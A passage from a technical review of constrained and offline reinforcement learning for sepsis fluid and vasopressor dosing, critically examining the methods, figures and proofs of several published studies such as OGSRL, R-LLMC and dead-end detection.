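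Designers can avoid such deadlocks with a finer grid or by ranking the rules, so that the filter breaks the lowest-ranked one. The four scenarios alone never cause a deadlock, since nine combinations always satisfy all of them. The risk grows as designers add rules for heart failure, brain injury and other conditions.

In other cases, the rules allow several doses but exclude the one the patient needs. A filter based on scenario B would block the high vasopressor dose that a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need, however large the estimated benefit, unless its designers had added an exception for that diagnosis.

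Adding a filter after training can make the policy's Q-values misleading, because they are calculated as if patients will get the doses it recommends later. Suppose the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient now and would give the top dose in the next window, where that dose has a value of 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 59.4, compared with 50 for a low dose now. If the filter will block the top dose and the best permitted dose is worth only 45, waiting is really worth about 44.6. The policy still withholds treatment, and the filter allows it, even though the low dose would have been better for the patient.

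Applying the rules in training as well fixes this. In each Q-learning update, the program takes the maximum over permitted doses only. The values then describe the treatment the patient will actually get.

### Zhang and Mi's two-stage system

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined a limit during training with a filter afterwards. They took four constraints from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline and tested their system on ICU-Sepsis. Training uses the Lagrangian method with implicit Q-learning, which learns the values of recorded doses without estimating those of untried ones. The filter checks each recommendation against the guideline.

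Over five training runs, Zhang and Mi's constrained policy had an average violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared. Filtering cut the rate to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. They describe this as a 97.2% reduction, but it is 98.2% based on their figures.

Enforcement therefore depended almost entirely on the filter, since more than one in five recommendations still broke a constraint after training designed to respect them. A filter would probably also bring the violation rate close to zero for a policy trained without constraints, though it would have to change more decisions. Constrained training is worthwhile only if it produces a policy that works better with the filter, which could be tested by comparing survival after filtering for policies trained with and without the constraints.

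The remaining violations are odd, because a filter that checks every dose against the same rules should leave none. Perhaps no dose satisfied all four constraints in some states, or the filter's checks differed slightly from the rules used for counting. Even a low rate per window adds up over a stay. If violations occurred at random in 0.41% of windows, about 4% of patients would have at least one in a ten-window stay, compared with about 93% at a rate of 22.88%. The true shares are probably lower, since violations tend to cluster in the same patients.

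The policy's survival rate before filtering was 78.4% and varied by 1.8 points between runs. The next table compares it with other policies in the same simulator, including two that Choudhary and colleagues trained with standard algorithms.

| Policy | Survival in ICU-Sepsis |
|---|---|
| Worst possible | 63.3% |
| Random doses | 78% |
| Clinician policy | 78% |
| Zhang and Mi's constrained policy, before filtering | 78.4% |
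| Q-learning | 84% |
| Deep Q-network | 86% |
| Best possible | 87.5% |

The constrained policy did no better than choosing doses at random. The constraints may not be the cause, because the two standard algorithms had the large advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of simulated patients, while an offline method learns from a fixed set of records. Zhang and Mi call their survival rate competitive, meaning compared with other methods in their own tests.

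Their abstract doesn't give the survival rate after filtering, the figure a hospital would care about because its patients would get the filtered doses. Even that figure would be a poor measure of harm, because ICU-Sepsis doesn't simulate the effects of rare doses, whether dangerous or life-saving.

The simulator also limits what a rule can check to the average measurements of the patients in each state. A bedside filter would use each patient's own measurements and might intervene more or less often than the filter did in the simulator.

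Finally, the violations are departures from a guideline, and a policy can follow a guideline closely and still overdose patients. A violation rate of 0.41% is good evidence that the filter enforces its four constraints, but it doesn't show how often the filtered policy would overload a patient with fluid.

### What exact checking can find

Gross's shield enforced the doses that gave the best achievable survival in the simulator and used no safety rules from doctors. He started with a network that copied the simulator's optimal policy, then let it keep learning by trial and error while the shield replaced each suboptimal dose with a randomly chosen optimal one. Such a shield could replace a cautious dose with a hazardous one if the hazardous dose led to better survival in the simulator.

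His method of checking the finished policy is more useful for safety. Once the policy is fixed, each state has only one dose, so the simulator becomes a chain of states with known probabilities. The model checker can then calculate how likely a patient is to reach any situation.

Counting the states where a policy breaks a rule can understate how many patients it would put in danger. The network chose maximum fluid without vasopressors in 20.4% of states, but 54.1% of patients would reach one of those states at some point. It chose the maximum of both drugs in 2.8% of states, but 10.3% of patients would receive that combination.

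To find out how often maximum fluid is dangerous, a researcher would have to label the states in which the patient is already overloaded with fluid and calculate how likely the policy is to give the maximum dose there. Gross suggests a similar query about withholding vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure but doesn't report a result. This would be a good test for any constrained policy because it gives the share of patients exposed as well as the average number of violations.

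The network's heavy reliance on the previous fluid dose is another reason for such checks. In the simulator, earlier doses and the patient's condition are correlated because both come from the same doctors' decisions. If a hospital dosed fluid differently, the policy might keep following the last dose when the patient's condition called for something else. A filter would catch this only when the resulting dose broke a rule.

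All of these probabilities are exact for ICU-Sepsis, but the simulator is an estimate from one hospital's records. The 63.3% floor on survival is the worst outcome from treatments that doctors gave fairly often. A policy that did something doctors never do could be far more deadly.

### Limits inferred from what doctors did

Fang and colleagues emphasise that fixed limits do not account for differences in the doses patients can tolerate. They therefore tried to infer the limits from treatment records. This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning because it works backwards from experts' behaviour to the constraints they seem to have obeyed.

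The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on MIMIC-III to imitate doctors' doses and predict how patients respond.
2. Ask the model for treatment sequences with an unrealistically high reward. Fang and colleagues assume that a policy could reach such rewards only by breaking the constraints, so they use these sequences, each ten windows long, as examples of violations.
3. Train a second network to give a low cost to the doctors' real sequences and a high cost to the invented ones. It reads the patient's whole history, since doctors also consider what came before.
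4. Train a policy to maximise reward while keeping this learned cost within a budget.

For comparison, they trained a policy with no constraint, using the continuous-dose method of Huang, Cao and Rahmani, and another with a cost they wrote by hand. Doses in the table are in µg/kg/min.

| Who chose the doses | Vasopressor above 0.75 | Change above 0.75 | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.27% | 2.45% | not given |
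| Policy without constraint | 7.44% | 21.00% | not given |
| Policy with hand-written cost | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Policy with learned cost | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

The hand-written cost produced a perfect record because the policy never gave a vasopressor. Fang and colleagues rightly call this too conservative. Under the learned cost, which they regard as a solution, the highest dose was only 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range they describe as typical. A patient in shock who needed 0.4 would get about a quarter of that. The learned cost removed the danger of overdosing largely by making underdosing a risk, which the table doesn't measure.

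Another of their results is hard to reconcile with such low doses. They measured the difference between each policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors' using the root mean square, an average that gives large differences extra weight. A policy that never gives the drug scored 0.32. Adding doses of at most 0.11 could raise that to no more than 0.43, but the learned-cost policy scored 1.13, further from the doctors than a policy that always gives the maximum dose (0.89). Fang and colleagues attribute this distance to caution, but caution can't explain it. Either the two results come from different versions of the policy or they use different units.

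The evidence of benefit is also weak. Fang and colleagues estimated how close a policy is to the best one by taking equal numbers of patients who survived and died, then picking the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's. With the learned cost, 60.0% of that half had survived, compared with 51.2% for the unconstrained policy in the table. But most of the difference came from a better learning algorithm, which reached 58.9% without a cost. The learned cost added 1.1 points, less than the variation between runs. The measure also favours low doses, because doctors give less vasopressor to healthier patients, who are more likely to survive anyway. Two standard off-policy evaluation methods disagreed, one ranking the policy first of ten and the other last.

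A more basic problem is that the method treats doctors' behaviour as the standard of safety. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the doctors' treatment was optimal. Yet doctors often gave more fluid to patients who were already overloaded, and a network trained to assign low cost to whatever doctors did would assign low cost to this too. A written rule can instead express what doctors believe they should do, even if they often don't do it.

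The learned cost rose with mortality, SOFA score and lactate, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that it captures unsafe treatment. But it would also rise if the network had only learned to recognise very sick patients. To be useful, the cost must distinguish a bad dose from a bad prognosis, and a correlation with death can't show that it does.

### Limits inferred from deaths

Researchers can also use deaths in the records to identify treatments to avoid, without assuming that doctors were right. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They try to find treatments that lead to dead-ends, reasoning that limited data may be enough to recognise a bad treatment even when it isn't enough to identify the best one.

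They train a network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Its value for a treatment, Q_D(s, a), then has a direct meaning. If Q_D is −0.8, the patient has at least an 80% chance of dying after that treatment, even with the best possible care from then on. A policy should satisfy

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a. With Q_D at −0.8, it may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues prove that this limit is enough to keep a policy from choosing treatments more often than their risk of leading to a dead-end allows, provided the values are correct.

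For the sickest patients, no policy can meet this condition. If all 25 treatments carry a 97% risk of death, the policy may choose each of them at most 3% of the time, which adds up to 75% rather than the required 100%. In a true dead-end, the limit for every treatment is zero. Doctors can use the condition to identify such patients, but not to choose a treatment for them.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea on 19,611 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 1,881 died. As a cross-check, they used a second network to estimate each patient's chance of recovery. They raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was above 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was below 75%, so a flag indicates high risk but doesn't prove that death is certain. The networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments that patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

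Even at that very low rate, about one flag in three could concern a survivor, because the test group contained 2,660 survivors and only 282 patients who died. If each patient contributed one treatment, there would be about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones. The method also missed most deaths at that stage.

It is harder to tell whether the flagged treatments caused any deaths. The values fell four to eight hours before a flag, about when doctors sharply increased both drugs. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed, since other treatments had better estimated values and the survivors and non-survivors had looked alike until then. But the two groups looked alike only in the recorded measurements, and doctors may have raised the doses because they saw a patient getting worse.

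Fatemi and colleagues count the last entry in a dying patient's record as the death, even when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. Some apparent dead-ends may therefore be points where staff or patients chose to stop treatment. If doctors gave up on a patient because of a flag, they could cause the death it predicted. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method to withhold care. They had not tested it at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

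In principle, this approach can find dangers that doctors left off their list, such as fluid for a patient with heart failure. A rule written by doctors, by contrast, is based on a stated mechanism of harm, so other people can check it against physiology and trials. The best use of dead-end flags may be to suggest new rules for clinicians to examine. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the approach to drugs that can damage the kidneys of sepsis patients.

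### Rarity as a warning sign

Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use "safe" in another sense, to mean that the policy tends to avoid treatments that seldom appear in the records. Their method, conservative Q-learning, achieves this by deliberately underestimating the value of those treatments. They added rewards during the stay based on APACHE II, a score of how ill an intensive care patient is, because a single reward at the end gives little guidance when stays are long and vary in length.

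This method estimates how common a treatment is, not whether it harms patients. It should help against the extreme recommendations that Tu and colleagues set out to prevent, because extreme doses are usually rare and their estimated values unreliable. But it offers little protection against harmful doses that doctors gave often, such as more fluid for a patient who already has too much. It may also steer the policy away from an unusual dose that a particular patient needs.

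## Keeping the policy close to treatments seen in the data

Like other researchers, Tu and colleagues call a policy safe when it keeps to treatments that appear in the records often enough to estimate their effects. The AI Clinician's rule of dropping rare transitions was an early version of this idea. Later methods build it into the learning, and some apply it to the patient's future condition as well as to the dose.

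### Why learning programs drift towards untried doses

A neural network returns a value for all 25 doses in every state, including doses that no doctor gave to a similar patient. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the errors in these untested values extrapolation error. As with doses that only a few patients received, picking the dose with the highest estimated value favours overestimates. A program that could experiment would try the overrated dose, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but one that learns only from past records can't correct itself this way.

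Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two programs at once on identical data, but only one controlled the robot, and the other performed much worse in every trial. A program trained only on an expert's actions soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

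Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, lets the program choose only among actions similar to those in the data. The version that suits the action grid comes from Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. A second network, G, learns to predict how often doctors give each dose in a given state. The policy may choose dose a only if

G(a | s) ÷ max G(â | s) > τ

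where the maximum is over all doses â, so the rule compares each dose with the most common one. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at 1 it imitates the doctors.

Suppose doctors treat patients like the woman with pneumonia in these ways, with the remaining 19% spread over doses of lower value:

| Dose | Share of doctors who give it | Estimated value |
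|---|---|---|
| Some fluid, no vasopressor | 50% | 50 |
| Some fluid, low vasopressor | 20% | 56 |
| Little fluid, moderate vasopressor | 10% | 61 |
| No fluid, maximum vasopressor | 1% | 90 |

Ordinary Q-learning would pick the maximum vasopressor dose. With τ = 0.3, a dose needs a share above 15%, so the policy picks fluid with a low vasopressor dose. Lowering τ to 0.1 also allows the moderate dose, and raising it to 0.5 leaves only the most common treatment. The Q-learning update applies the same restriction when choosing the best next dose, so the inflated value of 90 doesn't spread to earlier windows.

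However, a dose can have a large share even if few patients received it. If the records contain only five patients in some condition, a dose that one of them received has a share of 20%. The threshold is also loosest where doctors disagree most. If the most common dose has a share of only 10%, τ = 0.3 admits any dose with a share above 3%.

This method beat the other offline algorithms that Fujimoto and colleagues tested on Atari video games. They compare its behaviour to robust imitation because it mostly matched the program that produced the data, without that program's random moves. Similar behaviour in a hospital would remove some erratic decisions but would seldom find a better treatment.

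### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning bans nothing. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of doses the records don't support:

α × (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded))

The sum is over all doses, and the highest values dominate it. Training therefore pushes the highest values down and the value of the recorded dose up. In the simplest case, with a table of values and half the squared error as the main loss, each value settles at

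Q(s, a) = target − α × (m ÷ b − 1)

Here b is the share of doctors who gave the dose and m is its weight in the sum. Suppose 2% of doctors gave a dose with a target of 62, and half gave another with a target of 50. With α = 0.5, each dose gets a weight of 0.5. The rare dose loses 0.5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.02 − 1) = 12 points and the common dose loses nothing, so both end up at 50. Any larger α makes the policy choose the common dose.

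The policy can therefore still choose a rare dose if its value is overestimated by enough, just as it can still choose a dangerous dose if the reward penalty is too small. The adjustment also does not depend on why a dose is rare. Doctors may rarely give it because it is harmful, because few patients need it, or because nobody had thought of it when the hospital collected the data.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, penalized unfamiliar decisions by distance rather than frequency. For each recorded decision, he measured how far the patient's condition and dose lay from the ten most similar decisions in the records, and subtracted more reward for greater distances. The 30% of decisions with the smallest distances had no penalty. On MIMIC-III, the penalty reduced overall agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2% and slightly widened the average gap between the policy's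 vasopressor doses and the doctors', but it raised agreement near the end of stays from 75.0% to 86.4%. The penalty may have failed to bring doses closer to the doctors' overall because it applies only to decisions that doctors actually made, so it never directly lowers the value of an untried dose.

### Familiar doses can lead to unfamiliar patients

A policy can choose a common dose in every window and still produce a patient unlike any in the records. For example, if a fifth of doctors give 600 mL of fluid in a certain condition, and their choices are independent from one window to the next, only one patient in about 15,600 would receive that dose six times in a row. The AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions would include about one such patient. Real doctors tend to continue a treatment, which makes such sequences more common, but the number of matching patients still shrinks with every window.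 A policy that gives this dose for a day has given the patient 3.6 litres, and it has few similar patients to learn from.

Fujimoto and colleagues anticipated this and wanted a policy to prefer actions that lead to states familiar from the data. Their original method encouraged this indirectly by training two value networks and relying mainly on the lower estimate. The 2019 version for fixed sets of actions replaced that step with a different correction for overestimates, so it lost this protection. Conservative Q-learning has no direct control over future states either.

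### OGSRL: limits on states as well as doses

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, which Yan, Shen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, introduces OGSRL, a method that restricts doses and future states together. They used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour windows, and let the policy choose any amount of fluid and vasopressor instead of picking a cell in the grid.

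The method begins with a classifier, which the researchers call a guardian. It estimates how densely the recorded decisions cluster around each pairing of patient state and dose, and labels a pairing unsupported if the density is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the doctors' decisions, say 5%, counts as unsupported.

Next, a simulator predicts how a patient will respond by finding the most similar patients in the records and looking at what happened to them. The program practises in this simulator and learns a policy that maximises reward subject to

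E[Σ γʰ g(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ κ₀ and E[Σ γʰ cⱼ(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ κⱼ

where h counts the windows. The classifier's output g is 1 for an unsupported pairing and 0 otherwise, so κ₀ is a cost budget for time spent outside the data. Each cⱼ is the cost of breaking a bodily limit. There are two such limits: oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, should be at least 92%, and urine output should be at least 0.5 mL/kg/hour. Like any budget on an average, these allow some patients to go well outside the limits if others stay inside.

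The policy uses only 13 variables to describe a patient, chosen mostly for their correlation with the SOFA score. They include oxygen measurements, urine output and total fluid received, but neither blood pressure nor lactate. Without blood pressure as an input, the policy is poorly suited to dosing a drug meant to raise it, and it cannot directly learn the rules in scenarios A and B.

The reward is also unusual: in each window it is 1 divided by the SOFA score, and it doesn't include survival. A fall in SOFA from 4 to 2 adds 0.25 to the reward, while a fall from 12 to 10 adds only 0.017. The same two-point improvement therefore adds about fifteen times as much reward in a mildly ill patient as in a very sick one.

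### What the guarantee assumes

Yan and colleagues offer a proof that a policy within its support budget will, with high probability, keep patients in supported territory for a set number of windows. They also give a bound on the error in its estimated reward and safety costs. The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The density of records never falls below a fixed minimum inside the supported region. They call this a strong assumption in general but reasonable when learning from limited data.
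- The density changes smoothly from one patient state or dose to the next.
- The classifier consists of polynomials of a suitable degree. The experiments used the density estimate instead, because the polynomial version was too slow for a large dataset.
- The simulator's errors stay small over the chosen number of windows. They describe their argument for this as heuristic.

One step in the proof wrongly concludes that the region the classifier learns must lie within an ideal region inside the data. The proof shows only that the learned region is no larger than the ideal one, so the learned region could still lie partly or wholly outside it.

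The error bound would be of little use here even without that gap. For a policy with 13 measurements and 2 doses, it includes the term

√(log(1/δ) ÷ (N × h²⁸))

where N is the number of recorded windows, h is here the width over which the density estimate smooths the data, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, bringing this term down to 0.1 would take about 80 billion windows. The dataset has fewer than 400,000. A larger h shrinks this term but enlarges another one.

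The guarantee also concerns only where the policy goes, so it offers no protection from hazards that are common in the data.

### OGSRL's results

Yan and colleagues tested four learning methods with and without the classifier. Two learn directly from the records (model-free), and two train in the simulator. In the table, agreement is the share of decisions in which the policy's dose was within a set distance of the doctor's. "Stepped up" is the share of windows with low oxygen or low urine output in which the policy increased treatment. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who died.

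| Method | Agreement | Stepped up | Estimated mortality | Average change in fluid between windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.789 | 13.0% | 4.86% | 543 |
| – with classifier | 0.909 | 30.5% | 5.53% | 151 |
| A variant of conservative Q-learning | 0.827 | 3.9% | 4.81% | 460 |
| – with classifier | 0.827 | 30.2% | 5.17% | 273 |
| Simulator, no bodily limits | almost 0 | 2.5% | none obtained | 167,000 |
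| – with classifier | 0.571 | 36.9% | 2.32% | 985 |
| Simulator, with bodily limits | almost 0 | 49.6% | none obtained | 49,200 |
| – with classifier (full OGSRL) | 0.549 | 44.8% | 1.38% | 647 |
| Standard care | – | – | 6.32% | 648 |

The classifier mattered most for the policies trained in the simulator. Without it, they almost never matched doctors' choices and changed the fluid dose by 49 or 167 litres from one window to the next. These figures assume the unit is millilitres, as the value of 648 for standard care suggests. The simulator can't penalise such large doses properly because it predicts a patient's response from the most similar patients on record, none of whom received 49 litres. Preventing such doses is the clearest benefit of staying close to the data.

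For conservative Q-learning, the classifier raised agreement from 0.789 to 0.909 and estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. Both changes make sense if the classifier moved the policy closer to the doctors' choices, which had an estimated mortality of 6.32%. Estimated mortality rose in both model-free comparisons, although Yan and colleagues write that the classifier improved results on all metrics.

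The full method's estimate of 1.38% is 78% below standard care. This is the headline result in the conference abstract, but it comes from the same simulator in which the policy trained. The policy also differed from doctors in 45% of decisions, so a policy can stay within treatments supported by the data and still depart from what doctors usually do. The figure of 0.549 may also overstate agreement on vasopressors. The distance combines fluid in millilitres with vasopressor doses that are mostly below 1, so unless the researchers rescaled them, a difference of 100 mL of fluid would outweigh any plausible difference in vasopressor dose.

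### What the two bodily limits miss

A patient can have fluid overload without violating either limit. Suppose the man with 11.5 litres of excess fluid weighs 80 kg and is on a ventilator that keeps his oxygen saturation at 94%. If he passes 45 mL of urine an hour, he is above his lower limit of 40 mL. A policy could keep giving him 300 mL of fluid an hour, and neither limit would be violated until his lungs were so full that the ventilator could no longer compensate.

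The urine limit could even encourage fluid overload, because a policy trained on simulated patients may learn the doctors' habit of giving more fluid when urine output is low. The "stepped up" measure has a similar flaw. It counts an increase in treatment as appropriate whenever oxygen saturation is low, but more fluid is the wrong treatment if saturation is low because the lungs are full of fluid.

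Yan and colleagues report that the simulator-trained policy with bodily limits but no classifier spent less time than standard care in states that broke those limits. The same policy changed fluid doses by 49 litres between windows, so a policy can score well on both limits and still give doses that would kill a patient.

With the classifier, the full method cut the time with low oxygen by 49.8% and the time with low urine output by 19.6%. With the classifier but no bodily limits, the time with low urine output still fell by 19.0%, so the explicit limit seems to have contributed very little there. A cap on fluid balance would have been easy to add, because the policy already receives the patient's total fluid and total urine.

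### R-LLMC: a language model proposes and a value model selects

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes R-LLMC, a system that uses two models to choose a dose. The first, a small language model called Qwen3-4B, is trained to predict doctors' choices from a written list of the patient's measurements. It assigns a probability to each of the 25 doses, and the system samples eight candidates according to those probabilities. The second, a value model trained on patient outcomes, then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value.

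The number of candidates controls how far the policy can move from what the doctors did. If the dose the value model rates highest has a 10% probability under the language model, the chance that it appears among eight draws is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. At a probability of 1%, the chance is 7.7%. With eight draws, selection can make a dose at most eight times as likely as it is under the language model, whatever its estimated value.

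This restriction is softer than a threshold because it allows every dose to which the language model gives some probability. If one dose with a 1% probability has a badly inflated value in each of ten windows, the patient has a 55% chance of receiving such a dose at least once.

To reduce this risk, the value model makes two estimates for each candidate, and the system prefers candidates whose estimates roughly agree. If none of the eight candidates meets this test, the system considers them all. Pei and colleagues state that neither this preference nor the language model guarantees that the records contain enough similar cases.

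On 500 MIMIC-III patients kept out of training, the system's estimated value exceeded the doctors' by 0.214 (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. This estimate combines a model's predictions with importance weights, which were extremely uneven. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The effective sample size was 1.9, so the weighted part of the estimate had about as much information as two equally weighted patients would provide. Among 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, with the value model retrained on local data, the difference was 0.058 and the confidence interval included zero.

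Selection produced a similar improvement when Pei and colleagues replaced the language model with an ordinary neural network that also imitated doctors, so the language model wasn't the source of the gain. Before selection, that network's effective sample size was only 2.5, even though it only imitated doctors. Small differences from the doctors' choices in each window multiply over a stay, so close imitation in every window doesn't ensure that the records can support an estimate for the whole stay.

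A second language model writes an explanation after the system has chosen the dose, so the text can't affect the choice. In one example, the system continues the highest fluid level for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a large amount of fluid. A hypothetical reviewer reduces it to the lowest non-zero level. The example shows how a policy kept close to doctors' choices can keep giving fluid after the apparent need has passed.

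### Policies that account for their own uncertainty

Another approach estimates how unsure the program is about each dose. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained 25 networks on different samples of MIMIC-III patients and measured how much their predictions differed. They score each dose with

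β × (scaled value) + (1 − β) × (probability that a doctor would give it) − λ × (uncertainty)

A user who trusts the program sets β near 1, while a lower β keeps the policy closer to doctors' treatment choices. A larger λ steers the policy away from doses for which the networks' outputs differ. The team also used only nine dose combinations so that each would have more data.

Uncertainty was highest in patients close to death and in conditions with few records, where good decisions were most needed. Subtracting it doesn't necessarily help these patients. If the uncertainty is equal for all nine doses, their ranking stays the same, and the score would be better used to withhold the recommendation and alert the doctor.

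Even when all 25 networks agree on a dose, it could be wrong, because a sign missing from the data, such as mottled skin, would bias them all in the same way.

### When common practice is the danger

The two senses of safety conflict most clearly over fluid overload. Doctors gave the hazardous dose in 37.4% of the cases covered by scenario D, so it would count as familiar under every method in this section. Considering fluid alone, no other choice could have had a share above 62.6%, so the hazardous dose was at least about 0.6 times as common as the most common choice. Batch-constrained learning with τ = 0.3 would therefore allow it for the typical patient at risk. The method would also allow severe low pressure to go untreated, as it did in more than half of cases. Only scenario B's dose, which doctors gave 2.5% of the time, would usually be rare enough for the method to block.

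Designers can resolve much of this by applying a hazard rule first and then choosing among the remaining doses that have enough data. In scenario D, most overloaded patients received less than the hazardous amount, so the records contain many examples of the safer treatment. The policy can therefore avoid the hazard without recommending doses rarely seen in the data, although confounding still affects the estimates of the safer treatment's benefit.

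Safe treatments that doctors rarely gave are harder to handle. If less fluid and earlier vasopressors help patients with advanced kidney disease, as the CLOVERS subgroup suggests, a policy should be able to recommend that combination. But MIMIC-III ends in 2012, and doctors now start norepinephrine earlier, so the records may contain few examples of it. A strict support rule would then push the policy towards the older practice of giving more fluid. These policies also can't recommend removing fluid with diuretics, because their lowest fluid option is to give none.

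## What constraints cost in estimated benefit and in agreement with clinicians

Limiting a policy's available doses can lower its estimated benefit and its agreement with doctors. Researchers usually report both effects as drawbacks, but some of the lost benefit may have been estimation error, and a rule against hazardous doses is meant to produce some disagreement with doctors.

### The price of fewer sudden dose changes

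When Jia and colleagues retrained their network to make fewer sudden vasopressor changes, the estimated value of its policy fell from 10.9 to 8.07. The clinicians' value was 7.16, so the policy's advantage over them shrank by about three quarters, from 3.74 to 0.91. All three values use the same reward scale because the penalty for sudden changes was in the training loss, not the reward.

This is a large loss for a rule that a policy can satisfy by spending one window at an intermediate dose. Either most of the original policy's advantage came from sudden jumps in dose, or retraining changed much else. The second explanation seems more likely, since the retrained policy also gave vasopressors much less often. The loss therefore comes from the retraining as a whole, and the rule's share of it is unknown.

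The comparison with clinicians is also uneven. The clinicians' value is the average reward in the test records, while the values of both learned policies come from a patient model that Jia and colleagues fitted to the data. An optimistic model would overestimate both policies, and an overestimate of 0.91 would erase the retrained policy's advantage. Evaluating the clinician policy with the same model would make the comparison fairer.

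A lower estimated value may not mean worse outcomes for patients. Suppose the network estimates the value of a sudden top dose at 9 because a few patients happened to survive it, but the true value is 5. It correctly estimates the value of a gentler dose at 7. A constraint that forces the gentler dose lowers the estimated value from 9 to 7 but raises the true value from 5 to 7.

### A score with the penalties included

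Festor and colleagues report a median value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the version they retrained with penalties, and 0 for clinicians. They conclude that the expected trade-off between performance and safety is "not really apparent here". However, the retrained policy's score includes a 30-point deduction for each dangerous decision, and the original policy's score doesn't. They point out that this alone should lower the retrained policy's score. The 9.5-point drop therefore combines the penalties with any real loss of survival.

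A rough calculation can separate the two. The retrained policy still chose a dangerous action at 1.9% of decision points, or about 0.25 times per patient over a stay of 13 windows, which amounts to 7.5 penalty points. The remaining 2 points would correspond to a fall in survival of one percentage point. The table applies the same calculation to all three policies, ignoring discounting.

| Policy | Value on survival alone | Value with penalties |
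|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0 (reported) | about −8.5 |
| Original AI Clinician | 99.5 (reported) | about 91.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | about 97.5 | 90 (reported) |

On these figures the original policy is slightly better on both scales. That would be odd if retraining had found the best policy for the penalised reward, because it could have kept the original policy. But the gap is small enough that the change of learning method or the assumed length of stay could explain it. With stays of 16 or 17 windows, penalties would explain the whole drop. Festor and colleagues may well be right that making the policy safer reduced its benefit only slightly, but their values don't establish it.

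The values are also hard to believe. If survival earns 100 and death −100, a value of 99.5 means almost nobody dies, and a value of 0 for clinicians means half their patients do. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, report 21% mortality in a similar group of MIMIC-III patients, which would put clinicians at about 58 before discounting. A drop of 9.5 points is a tenth of the original policy's advantage over clinicians if they score 0, but nearly a quarter if they score 58.

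To settle the question, researchers would train both policies with the same algorithm, several times each, at a range of penalties that includes zero. They would then score the policies on survival alone, using the same patients and evaluation method, and report dangerous choices separately. The resulting curve would show how much estimated survival falls with each reduction in dangerous choices.

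### A comparison on one scale

In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) trained policies on MIMIC-III with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death in hospital. For the constrained versions, they limited violations of rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, such as giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluid or continuing aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised. They used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's value from the patient records.

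They ran the test with two descriptions of the patient. One used only structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The other also included clinical notes and the times when staff took measurements and wrote notes. These times give some indication of how ill a patient is.

| Policy | Estimated value | Guideline violations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| Structured data, no constraint | 0.591 | 18.2% |
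| Structured data, constraint | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| Fuller description, no constraint | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| Fuller description, constraint | 0.662 | 5.3% |

With the fuller patient description, the constraint cut violations by 60% and lowered the policy's estimated value by 0.017. That loss is 11% of the policy's advantage over clinicians, or less than one percentage point of survival. The fuller description had added 0.088, about five times that loss. If these estimates are right, designers could more than offset the value lost to a set of guideline rules by describing patients better.

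The constraint lowers the policy's score by so little that the drop could be noise. A policy using only structured data scores 0.574 in the study's main results and 0.591 in the constraint test, a difference as large as that drop. The 95% confidence interval for the unconstrained policy, 0.673 to 0.686, excludes the constrained policy's score of 0.662, but such intervals usually reflect which patients are in the test set, not how much results vary between training runs.

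A policy can also combine high estimated value with few hazardous doses. Wu and colleagues trained a language-model agent that had the lowest rates of unsafe doses among the methods they compared, and the best score on two of three value estimates. Their result doesn't show how much estimated value is lost by avoiding unsafe doses, because the agent differed from the other methods in many other ways.

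### Three ways to measure agreement

Agreement with clinicians can mean several things:

- **Exact match** is the share of decisions in which the policy and the doctor choose the same cell of the action grid.
- **Match within one level** also counts neighbouring cells, in which neither drug differs by more than one level.
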